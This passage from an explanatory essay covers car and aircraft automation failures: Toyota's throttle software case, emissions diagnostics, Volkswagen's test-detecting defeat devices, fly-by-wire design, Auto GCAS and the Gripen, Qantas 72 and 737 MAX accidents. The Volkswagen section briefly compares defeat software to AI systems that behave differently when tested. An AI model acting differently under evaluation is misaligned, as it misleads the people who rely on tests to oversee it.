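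An Oklahoma jury heard a more detailed case against the software in October 2013. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had crashed in 2007, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software engineer who had studied the source code, testified for the plaintiffs. He said that one task, among the programs that the processor runs in turn, calculated the throttle angle and also performed many of the safety checks. He said one flipped bit in memory could stop this task while the others kept running. The throttle could then stay open without many of its safeguards, and the timer meant to catch a stalled processor would not detect the failure. NASA had counted error-correcting memory among the car's protections, but Barr testified that the 2005 Camry's main processor didn't have it.

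Barr's side also deliberately stopped the task in a test car. The monitor chip had a check that could shut down the engine, but if the driver was already braking when the task stopped, the check did not act until the driver released the brake. Toyota's lawyers replied that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal and that Barr had no trace of such a failure in her car. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation, and Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

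Barr's evidence is strong on how the safeguards could fail. Putting control and checking in the same task is what E-Gas is designed to avoid. The evidence is much weaker on whether this happened to Bookout or anyone else. NASA had noted that neither the car nor the diagnostic tools could record what the software was doing before an event, so neither side had a record that could settle the matter.

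In 2012, before the trial, the National Academies' committee concluded that NHTSA was justified in closing its investigation on the evidence it had. But the committee was troubled that the agency could not answer questions about electronics convincingly without NASA's help, and it recommended a standing panel of outside experts.

Throttle rules changed slowly. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2002) proposed updating a standard from the mechanical era, but according to Kane and colleagues the agency dropped the plan in 2004 after carmakers protested. In 2012 NHTSA proposed requiring a brake override, which closes the throttle when the driver brakes. NASA considered this a broad defense because it works whether the unwanted acceleration comes from software, wiring or a floor mat. The requirement was still only a proposal when NHTSA returned to the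 subject in 2019, although many carmakers had adopted the override voluntarily by then.

### Onboard diagnostics

The trouble codes that NASA looked for existed largely because emissions law required them for faults that could increase pollution. The government did not require codes for faults that endangered the driver. A throttle fault lit the same general "check engine" lamp as a minor emissions fault, while the brakes had their own red warning light.

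A worn-out catalyst makes little difference to how a car drives, and regulators couldn't measure every car's exhaust, so they needed onboard diagnostics to enforce the emissions limits as cars aged. California required the first simple systems on 1988 models. The United States required a much broader version, OBD-II, on all new cars from 1996. Automotive IQ's *Sensors for Onboard Diagnostics and Emissions Monitoring* lists the parts the computer should check, including the catalyst, the fuel system, the exhaust sensors and the system that stops fuel vapor escaping.

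Most of these checks are indirect, because sensors that measured each pollutant would be expensive and fragile. To test a three-way catalyst, the computer compares readings from oxygen sensors in front of and behind it. The front reading keeps switching as the mixture swings, but the oxygen stored in a healthy catalyst keeps the rear reading fairly steady. As the catalyst wears out, it stores less oxygen, and the rear reading begins to switch like the front one. The computer detects misfires from small changes in the crankshaft's speed, because a cylinder that fails to fire doesn't push the crankshaft.

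For many parts, the engine computer has to report a fault before the fault raises emissions above about one and a half times the limit. It usually turns on the warning lamp only after the fault appears on a second trip, which reduces false alarms. A check may also run only under certain conditions, such as steady driving with a warm engine. A carmaker could therefore install a good check that hardly ever ran. The California Air Resources Board, which regulates air pollution, includes a performance ratio in its rules for heavy-duty engines that tracks how often each check runs in normal use.

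Several parts can each drift slightly without crossing their thresholds, but together they can push the car over the emissions limit. The checks also depend on the carmaker's own software. Relying on it is reasonable for finding worn parts, but gives no protection against a carmaker that has programmed the car to pollute.

### How Volkswagen's software recognized a test

To certify a car, a technician drives it on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. The fixed schedule makes results comparable, but it also allows software to detect the test. The same difficulty arises with AI systems, which may behave differently when tested. In 1995, General Motors agreed to recall 470,000 Cadillacs whose computers enriched the fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. The official test was run with it off. In 1998, seven makers of heavy-duty diesel engines settled a case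 over software that let nitrogen oxide emissions rise during highway driving. That settlement led West Virginia University to develop equipment that could measure exhaust from a moving truck.

Volkswagen began selling a new generation of diesel cars in the United States for the 2009 model year. Diesels burn fuel with excess air, so a three-way catalyst cannot remove their nitrogen oxides. Some of the cars stored these gases in a trap that needed regular bursts of extra fuel to clear it. Others injected a urea solution into the exhaust to turn the gases into nitrogen and water. Treating the exhaust fully used more fuel or urea and put more strain on parts of the exhaust system.

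The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that Volkswagen's software used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to recognize a test. On rollers, for example, a car can follow a long speed schedule without anyone turning the wheel. Moritz Contag and colleagues, who analyzed the code in 2017, found that it also compared the distance driven with stored curves for the official tests. The engine computer used the clean settings as long as the car stayed close to one of these curves, and switched to settings that treated the exhaust much less when the car departed from all of them. The legal term for such software is a defeat device.

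According to the facts Volkswagen admitted in its US criminal case, some cars developed hardware failures. Engineers suspected that the software was wrongly detecting tests during road driving, and that staying in test mode was overstressing the exhaust system. They then refined the software to use the steering angle to recognize tests more accurately.

The people who made the discovery were not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to know how diesels built for strict American limits performed in ordinary driving. It hired the West Virginia team, which put portable analyzers in three cars and drove them around California, and one as far as Seattle. The limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile. On the team's routes, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times that much and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW,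 generally stayed near or below the limit, so the equipment was probably not at fault and the standard could probably be met on the road. Both Volkswagens passed when the California regulator tested them on rollers.

The team published its results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and began a recall that December, but the regulator's new tests still found high emissions. One test repeated part of the standard schedule, so the car's software no longer detected the sequence it was programmed to recognize, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose as the test went on. The regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels. The company admitted the cheating to them in September 2015, and the EPA made it public two weeks later, reporting emissions of up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Their onboard diagnostics had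 given no useful warning, because the emissions equipment was working as Volkswagen had programmed it.

The EPA responded by adding tests that it did not describe to carmakers in advance. The European Union had been working on a road test since 2011, after its own researchers found high diesel emissions outside the laboratory. From September 2017, new models had to pass a test on public roads, with portable equipment measuring their emissions. At first they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and from 2020 up to about 1.4 times. Road tests are harder for engine software to detect because traffic, hills and weather vary. But the rules still restrict the temperature, altitude and style of driving, and a carmaker could try to exploit those restrictions.

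Europe's next standard, Euro 7, adds onboard monitoring of the emissions themselves. Kmiec, Weber and colleagues (2022) explain in *Application of automotive safety design methodologies to the development of Euro 7* that such a system should detect a car that exceeds the limits, whether one part has failed or several have drifted together. This would catch combined drift that separate component checks can miss, although carmakers would still supply the software.

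Courts were still dealing with the scandal a decade later. In May 2025, a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. It sentenced the former head of diesel development to four and a half years in prison and the former head of drive electronics to two years and seven months, and gave the other two suspended sentences. In August 2025, the European Court of Justice ruled that official approval of a car does not protect its maker from liability for an illegal defeat device. National courts may reduce damages by the benefit owners got from using the car and cap them at 15 percent of the price, as long as the compensation remains adequate. In October 2025, a trial opened at the High Court in London over claims that Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën had also used defeat devices, which the companies denied. Closing arguments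 were scheduled for March 2026.

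## Fly-by-wire: why aircraft gave up direct manual control

Aircraft began to lose their control cables well before cars did. In the first few decades of flight, pilots moved the control surfaces by muscle, using a stick and pedals connected to cables and pushrods. The elevator, a hinged panel at the tail, raises or lowers the nose. The ailerons, near the wingtips, roll the aircraft, and the rudder turns the nose left or right. As aircraft got faster, the air pressed so hard on these surfaces that pilots needed hydraulic power to move them, but cables still opened the hydraulic valves. Fly-by-wire removes the cables. Sensors measure the stick's position, a computer calculates how far each surface should move, and wires carry its commands to the actuators.

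The computer can also change what a pull on the stick does. With cables, a given pull always tilts the elevator by roughly the same angle, and the pilot has to judge how the aircraft will respond. The elevator's force grows with the square of the airspeed, so at twice the speed the same response takes about a quarter of the angle. A fly-by-wire computer can treat the pull as a request for a response such as raising the nose by 3 degrees a second. It compares the request with readings from gyroscopes and accelerometers and adjusts the elevator until they match. The pilot still decides where the aircraft goes, but does so by giving the computer a set point, and the computer controls the surfaces.

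### Aircraft too unstable for a pilot

Wires and computers weigh less and take up less room than the older controls. NASA's *F-8 Digital Fly-By-Wire Aircraft* (2002) adds that they need less maintenance and, in military aircraft, are harder for enemy fire to disable. But designers could save more weight by shrinking the tail, which meant giving up natural stability.

An aircraft is naturally stable in pitch if its lift acts behind its center of gravity. When a gust raises the nose, the extra lift behind the center of gravity pushes the nose back down. But the tail has to press down throughout the flight to keep the nose up, so the wing carries the tail's push as well as the aircraft's weight. Stein (2003), a control engineer at Honeywell, which supplied flight computers for unstable aircraft, explains that moving the lift forward reduces this extra load and makes the aircraft respond faster.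 If the lift moves ahead of the center of gravity, however, a gust that raises the nose creates lift that raises it further.

The Grumman X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, took this to an extreme. Its designers wanted it to be slightly unstable at supersonic speeds, which made it violently unstable at subsonic speeds because lift moves backward along a wing as an aircraft passes the speed of sound. Rogers Smith, one of the test pilots, recalls in the foreword to Johnsen's *Sweeping Forward* (2013) that technical experts wrote letters urging the team not to fly it.

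A small pitch disturbance in such an aircraft grows as *e*^(*pt*), where *t* is time and *p* measures the instability, so it doubles every ln 2/*p* seconds. Stein puts *p* at up to 6 per second, which gives a doubling time as short as 0.12 seconds. *Dynamics and Controls Flight Testing of the X-29A Airplane* (Gera, 1986) reports a doubling time of 0.14 seconds in the flight conditions where the pressure of the oncoming air was highest. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) rechecks Stein's analysis with detailed models of the aircraft and lists values of *p* from 1.5 on the landing approach to 5.2 at high speed. The table shows how much an uncorrected disturbance would grow.

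| Condition | Time to double | Growth in 0.025 s | Growth in 0.25 s | Growth in 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing approach (Grauer) | 0.46 s | 4% | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| Highest air pressure (Gera) | 0.14 s | 13% | 3.4 times | 12 times |
| Largest instability (Stein) | 0.12 s | 16% | 4.5 times | 20 times |

A 1-degree error would grow to between 3.4 and 4.5 degrees before a pilot with a quarter-second reaction time began to correct it. The first correction would be too small unless the pilot guessed how far the nose had moved, and a stronger correction based on that guess would risk hunting, the oscillation caused by a late, high-gain controller. Stein compares the task to balancing a one-foot stick upright on the hand. The X-29's computers corrected the pitch 40 times a second, so a disturbance could grow by only about 15 percent between corrections.

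Even a fast computer has little room for error with an aircraft like this. Stein demonstrated the limit with a theorem by Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs. Let *S*(ω) be the error with feedback divided by the error without it, for disturbances of frequency ω. Feedback helps wherever *S* is below 1 and makes things worse wherever it is above 1. For every controller that stabilizes the aircraft,

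∫₀^∞ ln |*S*(ω)| *d*ω = π*p*.

In a stable aircraft the right side is zero, so any improvement at some frequencies costs an equal deterioration at others. In an unstable one, the deterioration exceeds the improvement by π*p*. Stein assumed that the X-29 had to perform well up to 3 radians per second and that its hardware was dependable only up to 40. The smallest possible peak of *S* is then

exp[(6π + 3)/40] ≈ 1.7.

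That peak guarantees a phase margin of about 34 degrees. The phase margin is how much extra lag the loop can tolerate before its swings start to grow, with a full cycle counted as 360 degrees. US military standards called for 45 degrees. Several design teams argued for years over who was doing something wrong before they accepted that the aircraft could not meet the standard, and it flew under a special exemption. Grauer disputes how Stein arrived at 40 radians per second, since the airframe begins to flex at about 70, but finds phase margins of about 35 degrees at the most unstable conditions.

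The two X-29s made 374 test flights between 1984 and 1992, and Gera reports that pilots found the aircraft easy to handle near the runway. But the pilot could not take over if the automation failed. When the controller of such an aircraft fails, Stein writes, "you eject or you die". The X-29 therefore carried a triple-redundant digital system, backed up by three simpler analog channels (NASA, 2021). Redundancy can't help once the control surfaces are moving as fast as they can, a limit that contributed to the 1989 crash of a Swedish Gripen prototype.

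### How NASA's F-8 program built trust

By the time the X-29 flew, NASA had been flying a jet fighter by computer for twelve years. The program began in January 1971 with an old Navy F-8. Neil Armstrong, who had landed on the Moon using electronic controls and then worked at NASA headquarters, supported it. Before the first flight, the engineers removed every mechanical link between the cockpit and the control surfaces, so the pilot had no mechanical backup.

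The F-8's engineers took its main computer from the Apollo program. According to NASA (1975), that type of computer had averaged 70,000 hours between failures. The aircraft had only one, so the engineers added a backup built from three analog channels. The test pilot, Gary Krier, practiced for more than 200 hours in a ground simulator. For the first flight, on May 25, 1972, he took off toward thousands of feet of empty lakebed because nobody wanted to try the backup for the first time near the ground (Tomayko, *Computers Take Flight*, 2000).

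The first phase lasted until November 1973 and included 42 flights totaling 58 hours. Pilots deliberately flew on the backup for about 14 of those hours but never needed it, because the digital system did not fail in the air. The flights were good evidence that a computer could fly the aircraft well, but weak evidence that it would do so reliably. With 95 percent confidence, the digital system's 44 hours without a failure rule out only a failure rate above about one in 15 hours, while regulators expect a catastrophic failure on an airliner less than once in a billion flight hours. No test program could fly long enough to demonstrate that, so confidence had to come mostly from ground tests, the components' record and the way the designers combined them.

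In the second phase, NASA replaced the Apollo computer with three newer ones of a type also chosen for the Space Shuttle. The three shared their sensor readings and voted on each command, so two healthy computers could overrule a faulty one. Stein notes that even the best electronic equipment fails once every 1,000 to 10,000 hours. Taking the better figure, the chance that at least two of three computers fail in the same hour is about

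3 × (1/10,000)² = 3 in 100 million.

That is much lower than 1 in 10,000, but it assumes the failures are independent. If one failure in a thousand came from a cause that disabled all three computers, it would add 10 in 100 million to the risk, more than three times the estimate for independent failures. Software is the obvious common cause, because three computers running the same faulty program will all produce the same wrong answer. NASA therefore tested a separate backup program inside the computers that could take over after a software fault in all three main channels.

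The F-8 also helped solve a problem with pilots. In 1977, on the last free flight of the Space Shuttle prototype *Enterprise*, the vehicle began to swing up and down as it neared the runway because the pilot was over-correcting, as a steam engine's controller does when it reacts late and strongly. NASA reproduced the swings on the F-8 and developed a filter that weakened the pilot's commands when the stick moved rapidly back and forth.

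The F-8 made its 210th and last flight on April 2, 1985. Calvin Jarvis, who helped lead the program, credits the program with giving industry the confidence to build its own digital systems. He had a stake in that conclusion, and European engineers could also draw on Concorde, which had analog electrical controls with a mechanical backup. But the F-8 had flown without a mechanical backup for 13 years, and its designers had published how they did it.

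### What the Airbus A320's sidestick requests

The A320 entered airline service in 1988 with digital fly-by-wire controls and a small sidestick for each pilot. The pilot pulls the stick back to request a load factor, measured in *g*. Level flight is 1 *g*, and at 2 *g* everything on board feels twice as heavy. The pilot moves the stick sideways to request a rate of roll, up to 15 degrees a second. When the pilot lets go, the computers hold the flight path and, in ordinary turns, the bank angle.

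The computers also block commands that would take the aircraft outside safe limits, a function called envelope protection. For example, they allow no more than 2.5 *g* with the flaps retracted. They prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees and raise the nose if the aircraft flies much too fast.

The most important limit prevents stalls. A wing stalls when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, becomes too steep. The airflow then breaks away from the wing's upper surface and much of the lift disappears. As the A320 approaches this angle, the pilot's stick input begins to set the angle of attack instead of the load factor. Pulling the stick all the way back then gives the largest angle the computers allow, just short of the stall, and an associated function automatically applies full engine power. A pilot who sees a hillside ahead can therefore pull as hard as possible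 and get nearly all the lift the wing can produce. In an older airliner, the pilot would have to find that limit by feel and from the stall warning.

Boeing made a different choice for its first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777. Its controls become much heavier near the limits, but a pilot can exceed the limits by applying enough force. Supporters point to China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew recovered by pulling about 5 *g*, twice what an A320 would allow, and landed the badly damaged aircraft. Airbus's defenders can reply that the 747 first rolled out of control, which an A320's computers might well have prevented. The choice depends mainly on whether pilots will more often exceed a limit by mistake or need to exceed it to survive. Mistakes seem to be much more common, but the argument for hard limits also depends on the computers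 having accurate data about the aircraft's condition.

When failures leave the computers without enough reliable information, the A320 switches to simpler rules, known as control laws.

| Control law | Pulling the stick back | Moving it sideways | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Requests a load factor | Requests a rate of roll | Load factor, angle of attack, pitch, bank and speed |
| Alternate | Requests a load factor | Moves the roll surfaces in proportion | Load factor limit remains; the firm limit against stalling is usually lost |
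| Direct | Moves the elevators in proportion | Moves the roll surfaces in proportion | None, apart from warnings |

Each step down returns some of the work to the pilots, sometimes in the middle of an emergency, as happened in 2009 to the crew of Air France flight 447, who were flying a related Airbus model. If every flight control computer stops, pilots of the original A320 design still have mechanical rudder controls and a wheel for trimming the tail. Stein thought these would let a crew keep cruising and bring the aircraft down, but warned that losing the computers just before an automatic touchdown could be catastrophic.

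Direct law is possible only because the A320 is naturally stable. An X-29 pilot with a stick wired directly to the surfaces would lose control almost at once. Airbus gave up some of the efficiency of an unstable design and kept pilots as a usable fallback.

### Computers that check each other

Two computers normally control the A320's elevators and ailerons. Three others control the spoilers, which are panels on top of the wings that help the aircraft roll. Two of those three can also take over the elevators. Each computer has a command channel that calculates the surface movements and a monitor channel that repeats the calculation on its own processor. If their results differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over.

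This resembles E-Gas, but a car's monitor can cut the power, whereas an airliner in flight has no equivalent safe state. The airliner's monitor can safely shut down a computer only because another is ready to take over.

Airbus also tried to keep a single design mistake from disabling all five computers. The first two use a different brand of processor from the other three. Stein describes the A320 as having, in effect, four dissimilar channels, with software written by different teams in different programming languages. The drawback, he notes, is that different programs rarely produce exactly the same number, so engineers must again choose a margin that catches errors without disconnecting working computers.

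As with E-Gas, none of this catches a mistake in the shared requirements. A second calculation also doesn't help much if both channels accept the same false reading. Passengers on Qantas flight 72 were injured in 2008 because of this weakness.

### A system that takes control at the last moment

Envelope protection does not stop a pilot from flying a working aircraft into the ground. Such accidents, called controlled flight into terrain, caused 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths and 26 percent of aircraft losses, according to Air Force figures in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant to prevent these crashes. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 *g*.

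The developers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. Preventing collisions came last because fighter pilots often fly low and dive toward the ground on purpose. A system that interrupted them unnecessarily could be dangerous, and pilots would want to switch it off. So Auto GCAS waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up, and the pilot can override it.

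An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 800 feet per second, about 550 miles an hour, loses 400 feet of height every second. Rolling upright might take one second, and so 400 feet. The aircraft then loses another 670 feet as a 5 *g* pull levels it out along an arc with a radius of about 5,000 feet. The system has to act about 1,070 feet above the terrain, plus a safety margin, which leaves less than three seconds before impact. It can wait that long only because it doesn't need time to notice the danger and decide.

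Before Auto GCAS entered service, testers flew 103 flights and recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. The US Air Force began using it on F-16s in late 2014. In one case, a student pilot in Arizona fainted during a hard maneuver and the aircraft fell toward the ground. Auto GCAS rolled it upright and started the recovery, and the student then woke up and pulled harder.

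Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, the highest published total. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count is dated, and both come from organizations that helped develop the system. Still, it is hard to see how an unconscious pilot could have recovered without it. The laboratory's estimate that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these fatal crashes is less certain, since a count of saves leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent.

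The system is spreading to more aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes an expansion and upgrade of the F-16 version. The U.S. Navy will install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. In December 2026, Maariv's *A Deal Worth Tens of Millions of Dollars* (in Hebrew) reported that Israel had ordered a system for its F-16s that takes control when a crash is imminent, even if the pilot is unconscious.

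### Do fly-by-wire airliners crash less?

Airliners make enough flights for their accident rates to be meaningful. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025*, published in 2026, sorts Western-built jets and a few others into four generations by their technology. The third generation, from 1980, has electronic cockpit displays and computers that manage navigation. The fourth, which began with the A320, has fly-by-wire with envelope protection. The rates below are per million flights, averaged over the ten years to 2025.

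| | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Fatal accidents, leaving out those with casualties only on the ground | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond economic repair | 0.44 | 0.10 |

Envelope protection should prevent loss of control in flight. Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* puts the rate of fatal accidents from loss of control 91 percent lower for fourth-generation aircraft than for third-generation aircraft. Fourth-generation aircraft had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025, with no fatal accident of this kind in the last ten years.

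Airbus has a commercial interest in the result. It introduced the technology that defines the fourth generation, and its aircraft made 79 percent of that generation's flights in 2025. How the company grouped the accidents is a bigger concern than its data, which came from official reports and industry databases as well as its own records. It defined generations by technology rather than date of manufacture, so the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, belongs to the third generation, while an A320 from 1988 belongs to the fourth.

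Airbus's definition of loss of control also excludes accidents that resulted primarily from the failure or malfunction of an aircraft system, including one related to its design. The 91 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about crashes that the automation itself might cause. Those crashes do count toward the overall fatal accident rate, which is still about three times lower for the fourth generation. If automation has created new accidents, they have not been numerous enough to cancel the gain. However, the comparison does not include a fourth-generation Boeing 787 that crashed in June 2025, killing 260 people. Airbus left it out because investigators had not yet determined the cause.

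Much more than the flight controls changed between the generations. The 91 percent figure comes from comparing average rates since 1958. Third-generation jets made many of their flights in the 1980s and 1990s, when flying was generally more dangerous, while a much larger share of fourth-generation flights is recent. Airbus also credits better training, regulation and safety culture. The newer aircraft may also fly more often for airlines with good maintenance and well-trained crews.

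Runway accidents give a rough idea of how much these other changes matter. Envelope protection does little to stop an aircraft from running off a runway, yet the fatal rate for those accidents is 60 percent lower in the fourth generation. If the same general improvements also cut loss-of-control accidents by 60 percent, then for every 100 such accidents in the third generation, the fourth would have 40 without envelope protection. It actually has 9, so protection would account for a further cut of about 78 percent. This estimate is crude because newer aircraft also have better tools for managing landing speed, which are irrelevant to some losses of control. A better test would compare aircraft of similar age from both generations, flown by the same airlines in the same years.

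## Flight computers that acted on wrong data or exceeded their limits

A flight computer can cause an accident without breaking down. If a sensor reports a false angle of attack, the computer may push the nose down to prevent a stall that isn't happening. False sensor data led to injuries on Qantas flight 72 and set off both Boeing 737 MAX crashes. If the pilot and the computer together command more movement than the control surfaces can deliver, the aircraft responds late and can start to swing. Sweden's Gripen fighter crashed twice because its control surfaces could not keep up with the commands. Corrupted data inside a computer is the leading explanation for the sudden drop of JetBlue flight 1230 in 2025.

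### The Gripen crashes of 1989 and 1993

The JAS 39 Gripen is naturally unstable, so its computers constantly move the control surfaces to keep it steady. The pilot's commands also move these surfaces, and the hydraulic actuators that drive them have a maximum speed.

Suppose a surface can move at 50 degrees a second. If the combined command swings 5 degrees to each side once a second, the surface never needs to exceed 31 degrees a second, and it follows closely. A swing of 20 degrees to each side would need 126 degrees a second at its fastest point. The surface then travels back and forth at its top speed and never gets past 12.5 degrees. Its lag φ is given by

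cos φ = π*R*/(2*A*ω),

where *R* is the top speed, *A* the size of the commanded swing and ω its frequency in radians per second. Here φ is 51 degrees, or 0.14 seconds, which is well over the X-29's phase margin of about 35 degrees. A loop that is stable for small commands can therefore become unstable for large ones.

More generally, Stein says that an unstable aircraft under automatic control is only "locally stable", because a disturbance beyond a certain size grows faster than the control surfaces can correct it. When he simulated the X-29 with a limit on surface speed, it handled small commands normally. At larger commands the surfaces reached their top speed, and a very slight further increase made the aircraft diverge.

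The first Gripen prototype crashed while landing at Linköping on February 2, 1989. FFV Aerotech's *Haveri med JAS 39 Gripen* (1989), a staff bulletin issued that day, reported that the aircraft touched down, veered and overturned, and that the pilot, Lars Rådeström, had light injuries. Stein, relying on press reports, wrote that the hardware had worked but the control laws had become unstable when the control surfaces were moving as fast as they could. Engineers redesigned the control laws, but Stein expected only a limited improvement because gentler control of an unstable aircraft reduces its performance.

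The same pilot was flying on August 8, 1993, when a production Gripen crashed during a display over central Stockholm. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by Sweden's accident investigation board (SHK), reconstructs the flight from its recorders. At a height of about 270 meters, the pilot came out of a slow left turn by moving the stick fully right and slightly forward. The roll built up about 25 percent faster than in rehearsal, and the aircraft rolled past level. He corrected to the left, and the control surfaces began moving at their top speed. The aircraft now responded later than he expected, so his corrections enlarged the swings in both roll and pitch.

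When the pilot pulled back hard to level the aircraft, the stabilizing software was commanding the same movement. The nose shot up, and the control surfaces could not move fast enough to stop it. The aircraft stalled too low to recover. The pilot lost control about 2.5 seconds after starting to leave the turn and ejected less than four seconds later. About 15 people on the ground reported injuries, mostly minor, though one woman spent about three weeks in the hospital with burns.

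The Gripen had a light to warn the pilot when its control surfaces had been moving at full speed for too long. Its designers had delayed every warning by about a second to reduce false alarms from certain sensors. They hadn't analyzed how the delay would affect each warning, and this light came on too late for the pilot to do anything.

Saab, the manufacturer, already knew that this version of the software could let the aircraft stall. Its engineers thought the margin was sufficient because pilots didn't normally use the stick that way. SHK called this judgment reasonable, but thought Saab should have analyzed the problem more deeply given what it knew about the limits on how fast the control surfaces could move. Saab had also checked the aircraft's handling mainly in simulators, where pilots were calmer. During similar landings, three test pilots averaged 14, 24 and 11 on a measure of stick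 activity in real flight, and 10, 7 and 2 in the simulator. The display pilot had broken his limits on height and angle of attack, but later simulations showed that the aircraft could stall at angles well within the limit.

FV-Nytt's *JAS-kommissionens rapport om Gripen-projektet* (1994) reported that a parliamentary commission also criticized the government because ministers should have told parliament more clearly about the control-system problems in the years before the first crash.

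### Qantas 72: spikes 1.2 seconds apart

Unlike the Gripen's computers, those of Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on October 7, 2008, received wrong data. The aircraft had three air data units, each of which supplied angle of attack, airspeed, altitude and other quantities. At 37,000 feet, one unit began sending brief false values, or spikes. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces many of the spikes to a processor that combined the value of one quantity with the label of another, so that an altitude, for example, could arrive labeled as an angle of attack. The unit marked its false air data as valid and had no self-test for this kind of error.

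The flight control computers compared the three angles of attack. If all three agreed, the computers used the average of units 1 and 2. If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the others, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, so that a brief error would not move the elevators suddenly. The table shows a simplified version of this logic with illustrative angles.

| Time after first spike | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Value the computers use |
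|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2° | 2° | 2° (average) |
| 0 seconds | 50° | 2° | 2° (held) |
| 0.5 seconds | 2° | 2° | 2° (held) |
| 1.2 seconds, with a second spike | 50° | 2° | 26° (average) |

The computers were vulnerable at the end of the hold, when they went back to using current readings. They accepted a second spike that came at that moment and calculated that the wing was about to stall, so the stall protection pushed the nose down.

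The aircraft pitched to 8.4 degrees below the horizon and threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the computers did not respond for about two seconds. The aircraft lost 690 feet before he returned it to its cruising height. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again, less severely. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

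The crew had little chance of preventing this. False stall and overspeed warnings had been sounding for two minutes, but none of the messages indicated a problem with the flight controls. The captain had stopped trusting his own display and was flying by the standby instruments and the copilot's display, but the computers went on using the faulty unit.

Airbus had developed the system in 1991 and 1992 with peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations, none of which exposed the flaw. The accident was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft, a rate that ATSB considered within the certification limit for a failure of this severity. The investigators never found out what triggered the spikes. They considered a high-energy particle hitting a chip but had too little evidence to decide. According to ATSB's safety-issue record (2011), Airbus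 redesigned the rule so that false data from any one unit could not affect it, which was a good remedy because it works whatever causes the spikes.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor and a repeated command

On the 737 MAX, cables still connect the pilots' control columns to the hydraulic units that move the elevators, so its pitch control is not fly-by-wire. But a computer could also tilt the horizontal stabilizer, the larger tail surface that carries the elevators, without any command from the pilots. In the accidents, as on Qantas 72, a computer acted on a false angle of attack and moved a surface that pushed the nose down.

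Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, mounted further forward and higher. At high angles of attack, their casings produced extra lift, which made the control column easier to pull back when certification rules required it to get harder. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) compensated by tilting the stabilizer to lower the nose. It worked only with the flaps retracted and the autopilot off.

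Each MCAS activation could move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second, which takes about nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the column. But if the angle of attack still read high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again from the stabilizer's current position. If a pilot reversed only 2 degrees of each movement, the stabilizer would end up half a degree further nose-down each time. After ten activations that would add up to 5 degrees, roughly all the nose-down travel available.

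The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one per flight. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators concluded that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept trimming it back up, then handed the controls to the first officer, who trimmed back too little. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people. The previous evening, a different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft, used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor, and landed safely.

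On March 10, 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, its left sensor's reading jumped to about 75 degrees while the right sensor read about 15. The crew knew about MCAS from the bulletins that followed the first crash, and they used the cutout switches, which left them a hand-turned wheel for moving the stabilizer. The engines were still at takeoff power, and the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept the crew from turning the wheel. They apparently reconnected the motor, MCAS activated again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault for the false reading. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought a bird had probably hit the sensor, and said the Ethiopian report gave too little attention to the crew's handling of speed and thrust.

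In its safety case, Boeing relied on the pilots as the fallback and assumed they would recognize an unwanted MCAS activation as a stabilizer problem and respond within about four seconds, by which time the stabilizer would have moved about 1.1 degrees. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. The NTSB found that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to the stabilizer moving, but not in combination with the stall warning and conflicting airspeed readings that a faulty sensor would also produce. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

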